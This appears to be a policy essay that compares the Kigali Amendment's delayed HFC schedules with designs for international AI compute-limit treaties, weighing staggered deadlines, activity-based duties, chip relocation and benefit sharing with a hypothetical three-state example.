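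### Harm that adds up and harm from one system

The warming from HFCs depends on how much gas the world releases in total. Group 2's later schedule might cancel out less than 4 per cent of the amendment's benefit by 2050. If one small country ignored its limits altogether, the other countries' cuts would still do almost as much good.

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt to dangerous AI development "must extend to all countries", because anyone who built a superintelligence would endanger everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just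 their share of the world total. A country that uses 0.1 per cent of the world's HFCs hardly affects the climate, but 0.1 per cent of the world's AI chips is about 17,000 H100-equivalents.

A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, a post about another draft treaty, applies the same reasoning to exemptions. The commenter writes that nobody knows how to build very advanced AI safely, so it doesn't matter whether a company, an army or an international organisation builds it.

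Some harms from AI do add up across countries, however. Finke's list of risks includes unemployment as well as engineered pandemics and systems that escape human control. A small state that started late would add little to world unemployment, so Kigali's approach might suit a limit aimed at that problem. Cyberattacks are harder to classify. Each attack does limited damage, but if a developer in a late-starting state released a model that was very good at hacking, criminals everywhere could use it.

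The case against delays therefore depends on how likely one thinks it is that a single system would cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. When asked about AI that could outperform humans at every task, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Delays would be awkward to negotiate, because the governments most willing to accept strict limits would probably be those most worried about catastrophe, and so would have the strongest reasons to object to anyone else's delay.

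Experts also disagree about where the danger begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a ceiling on training runs. These ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A state whose compute doubles every year would take about ten years to grow from the lowest ceiling to the highest, so the choice of ceiling could matter more than a four-year delay.

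### A leader, an ambitious state and a small user

The effect of a delayed freeze depends heavily on which state gets the delay. Suppose an agreement freezes the leading state at 100 units of compute. An ambitious state has 5 units and a small user has 0.1, and both double their compute every year for four years before their own freeze. By then, the ambitious state has 80 units and the small user has 1.6.

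This might be tolerable if every unit did the same harm each year, as is roughly true of HFCs. Over the four years the leader would use 400 units, the ambitious state 75 and the small user 1.5, which is less than half a per cent of the leader's total.

Suppose a single training run is dangerous if it occupies 20 units' worth of chips until the model is finished. The ambitious state could carry out such a run after two years, halfway through its delay. The small user would need more than seven and a half years, so a four-year delay would be safe for it. The leader could do it on the first day, because a freeze at 100 units leaves it with five times the compute it needs.

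These times shorten as training methods improve, a problem that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) also raises. That paper uses an older estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, whereas Ho and colleagues found a factor of six. The table applies both rates to the hypothetical case.

| Compute needed for a dangerous run | Ambitious state can do it after | Small user can do it after |
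|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 units | 2 years | 7.6 years |
| Falls threefold a year | 9 months | just under 3 years |
| Falls sixfold a year | 7 months | 2.1 years |

At either rate, even the small user could carry out a dangerous run before its four years were up. The table assumes that all three states get the new methods at once and can use all their chips on one model. A small user with few experienced engineers would probably take longer. Still, a delay that looks safe when negotiators agree to it may become unsafe before the four years end.

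### Three possible designs

Negotiators could copy the Kigali schedules by giving late-starting states later baseline years and a later freeze on their total compute. They could also set one training limit for all states from the start and let some of them begin reporting and inspections later. A third design would apply the same duties in every country, and each duty would begin when someone did a particular thing, such as building a large data centre.

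The table applies these designs to the hypothetical case. In the second and third designs, nobody may use more than 10 units to train a model, which is half the dangerous level. In the third, a site must also register once it has 1 unit and admit inspectors once it has 5. For simplicity, each state keeps all its chips at one site.

| | Kigali copied directly | One training limit, later inspections for some | Duties set by activity |
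|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (100 units) | Total frozen, but a 20-unit run is still possible | No run above 10 units, inspections at once | No run above 10 units, inspections at once |
| Ambitious state (5 units) | No limit for four years | No run above 10 units, inspections within a year | No run above 10 units, inspections at once |
| Small user (0.1 units) | Frozen at 1.6 units after four years | No run above 10 units, inspections after four years | Must register after about 3.3 years, at 1 unit |
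| Main weakness | The ambitious state can do a dangerous run after two years | Nobody checks the small user for four years | Someone has to notice when a site reaches a threshold |

Copying Kigali does badly on safety and is not very fair. The delay most benefits the ambitious state, whose growth most worries its rivals, by letting it add 75 units. The small user adds only 1.5 units and is then frozen at less than 2 per cent of the leader's compute, and a state with no AI industry would gain nothing.

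Under a common training limit, the ambitious state could keep buying chips for hospitals, search engines or scientific work, as long as it did not use too many of them to train one model. Inspections there would have to begin within a year, because by then the state would have 10 units and could soon break the limit in secret. At its current growth rate, it would take the small user more than six years to be able to break the limit, so inspections there could begin later unless it started importing chips much faster.

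The limit would need frequent revision. If the compute needed for a dangerous run fell threefold a year, it would drop from 20 units to 10 in under eight months, and a run at the permitted maximum would then be dangerous. The later inspections would also have to happen sooner.

A framework convention, a treaty whose members agree on general duties first and add detailed protocols later, could accommodate some of these differences. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that the researchers Maas and Villalobos recommend this form for AI, partly because some duties can be more specific than others. Framework conventions have been slow to set limits, as the ozone convention of 1985 had no binding ones at first. Finke proposes setting limits on AI from the beginning and deciding later when to relax them.

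Rules based on activity also stagger countries' duties, without requiring a list of countries. A country with few chips would have no duties until it had enough for the rules to apply. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, proposes binding rules only for systems above a threshold of compute and capability, voluntary technical cooperation below it, and national discretion over everything else.

This approach might also be easier for China to accept than a general slowdown. In December 2026 Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao thought restrictions should target systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

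The activity-based design has a practical weakness in states without a regulator. If the small user's first large data centre triggered inspections, the state would need qualified inspectors before the building opened. Another speaker at the same forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, cautioned that even the companies may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit. Duties based on capability would therefore have to begin well below the level that worries people.

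### Moving data centres to late-starting states

A company that faced limits at home could build in a state whose limits had not yet started. In the hypothetical case, shipping only 15 units of chips to the ambitious state would bring that state to the 20 needed for a dangerous run and eliminate the two-year wait. The company could do the same in the small user's territory with a single large data centre. The figure of 7.6 years assumes that nobody does this.

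Finke cites Epoch AI data showing that one company completed a frontier data centre in about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve months. A four-year delay would leave ample time to build a data centre, train several models and move the results elsewhere.

Copying Kigali's accounting rules would even encourage this. Under the ozone treaty, a country subtracts its exports when it calculates consumption. If the leader could subtract 15 units of exported chips in the same way, it could buy 15 new ones and still report 100. Its companies could then use the new chips at home and the exported ones over the internet.

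The ozone treaty's trade ban would not solve the problem, because it covers only trade between members and non-members, and a late-starting state would be a member. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the ban removed the competitive advantage of staying outside the treaty. Group 2 countries can buy HFCs from other parties before their freeze, and an AI agreement with the same rule would allow unlimited chip exports to the states with the fewest duties.

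Negotiators would need a trade rule for members too. They could count chips towards the limit of the state whose companies own or use them, or bar late-starting states from hosting foreign developers unless inspectors have access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes combining supply-chain controls, licences and export controls to prevent training runs above a set size. Scher and colleagues would track every new chip from the factory and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A company would then gain little by moving abroad, because its chips would still be monitored.

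Such rules could probably stop most large relocations for now, because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all leading AI chips and a big data centre is hard to hide. Remote use of data centres is harder to control. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington to crack down on Chinese companies' use of data centres outside China, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The US rule of November 2026 is meant to do this, but it relies on suppliers knowing who their customers' customers are. And once a company has trained a model, it can send copies anywhere over the internet without going through customs.

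### Who would ask for a delay

At Kigali, the countries that asked for the latest dates got them. This did little damage, because a country gains no power over its rivals by using more refrigerant. Many governments think AI does give a country such power. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). If other leaders agree with him, some of the states most eager for a delay will plan to use the extra time to catch up.

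A rival's delay would also weaken the leader's reason to sign. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Anthropic takes a similar view of pauses by companies, writing that developers in several countries would have to stop "under the same conditions" and be able to check on each other (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

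The ozone treaty's categories would cause trouble in an AI agreement. China is a developing country under that treaty, and its HFC freeze came five years after most developed countries made their first cut. Finke puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stood still during a five-year delay while China continued at its current pace, China might catch up within the first year. American governments would probably not accept that.

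Even unequal limits that start on the same day can cause resentment between rivals. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than the United States and Britain, but in 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

One remedy would be to attach a low temporary ceiling to any delay, as the original ozone treaty did for CFCs. Suppose a state could delay its duties by four years only if it stayed below 5 units. The small user could easily accept this, since it would reach only 1.6 units. The ambitious state would have to stop growing at once, so the delay would be worth little to it. The delay would therefore attract states that wanted time to prepare rather than time to catch up. The ambitious state might then refuse to join, and the others would have to offer it something else.

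Developers and governments are still far from that kind of bargaining. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and oversight can catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the idea but did not help work out the details. Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering" in response. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks after a summit later that month, but Kanchwala reports that its status was unclear by December.

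### Waiting for a substitute

India could reasonably expect HFC substitutes to get cheaper while it waited. Some companies also stood to gain from faster limits. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* describes how chemical firms, including large American ones, were already patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in spreading them through the treaty.

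Frontier AI has no comparable substitute. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and would protect specialised AI such as self-driving cars. That might satisfy a hospital that wants help with its records or a ministry that needs translations, but it would not satisfy a government that wants a better model than its rivals have, because those rivals could use the existing models too.

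Under the Kigali Amendment, a later start also gives substitutes for HFCs time to get cheaper. While a late-starting state waits to accept AI limits, however, the restricted activity itself gets cheaper, so a delay would make the limits easier to violate without making them easier to comply with.

The nearest equivalent of a new refrigerant would be a reliable way to make very capable AI safe. Finke suggests that members might relax their limits after progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI, though how much progress is enough remains an open problem. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. If researchers found such a method, members could relax the limits for everyone at once, and latecomers would need no separate schedule.

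*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes to move advanced AI development into one international project while states halt it elsewhere. It cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for replacing a dangerous technology with a safer one. The comparison is weak because manufacturers already knew that HFCs could cool a refrigerator without directly harming the ozone layer. An international project would still have to discover how to build advanced AI safely, and its failure might do the same harm as a company's.

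### What could replace the Multilateral Fund

A state that accepted an AI training limit would have to pay for regulation and inspection, and would give up whatever it might have gained from training larger models. Unlike the countries that the Multilateral Fund helps, it would have no factories to convert.

A fund could cover the first quite easily. It could pay for chip registers, model-testing laboratories and inspectors' salaries, much as the Multilateral Fund pays for national ozone offices and customs training. Since these costs should be small compared with those of an AI industry, a fund might also let many states start inspections earlier and so reduce the need for delays. Its governing body could also follow the Multilateral Fund's, which IDOS's *World Ozone Day* describes as having equal numbers of representatives from developed and developing countries.

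Countries would need access to AI, rather than money, to offset the second cost. ICT4Peace argues that no binding regime will win broad support unless access is part of the same bargain. It suggests helping countries adapt open models, pooling compute within regions and treating open models as public goods. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists winning cooperation on AI governance among the reasons to share benefits, alongside economic growth and countries' wish to control their own technology.

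Several existing proposals could form part of such a bargain. A UN advisory body recommended a global fund to support access to compute, as Fortune (2024) reported. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests a global centre for training and technology transfer, modelled on an existing UN climate centre. China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and helped launch a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race*. None of these offers requires the recipient to accept limits on AI.

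The hypothetical case suggests that the leader could offer enough access to persuade small users, but not a serious competitor. If the leader let the small user run programs on 2 of its 100 units, the small user would have more than twenty times as much compute as before, while the leader would lose only 2 per cent of its own. To give the ambitious state as much compute as that state expects to gain in four years, the leader would have to hand over 75 units, which it would never do.

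Offering states finished models or computing time in monitored data centres would be safer than giving them chips, which they could later misuse or pass on. But the provider could cut off this access during a political dispute. Governments that have watched the American chip rules change would probably want several providers, or treaty guarantees that no single supplier could withdraw access on its own.

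### Unfair to latecomers or unsafe for everyone

Critics of uniform limits argue that the leading states built their industries without restrictions and would now deny others the same chance. Climate negotiators have long dealt with this complaint through the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which countries share a duty but the richest do more. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper that proposes applying an updated version of this principle to AI's effects on the climate. The argument also applies to limits on AI itself, because an equal ceiling is less of a burden on a state that has already exceeded it and kept the results.

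Scher and colleagues estimate that China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴. Under the draft, companies in China and the United States could keep using models that a laboratory in Lagos or Jakarta could never legally train. Anyone can download those two models, which weakens the complaint, but the best American models can't be downloaded.

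Latecomers would also have little say. The MIRI draft would put the agreement under an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, any contested change to the schedules needs the support of a majority of developing countries. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) says AI governance already neglects many developing countries' priorities. Cai and Guan, in *The Differentiated Global South*, think developing countries need more than representation. They also need the ability to evaluate models, build datasets and obtain compute, in Cai and Guan's view.

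These are good arguments for votes, money and access, but weaker ones for letting some countries train dangerous models after others must stop. If such a model escaped control, it would also harm people in the country that trained it, and the leading countries' worse behavior in the past would not reduce that harm.

Some oppose any delay because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore want to set limits early and stop well short of the danger. They point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Waiting would also let more chips spread around the world and give states time to build secret facilities. On this view, four years of unrestricted training in one country could undo the restraint of all the others, and no later cut would reverse the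 damage, whereas a country that used too much HFC could use less afterwards.

This argument is convincing for a limit on the largest training runs if a single system could be catastrophic. It is less convincing for paperwork and inspections in states that could not yet break the limit, and requiring the same dates for these duties might keep some governments from joining. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to add countries over time, and they describe a staged approach that begins with transparency and confidence-building before the full limits apply. But countries that had not yet joined would face export controls on AI chips.
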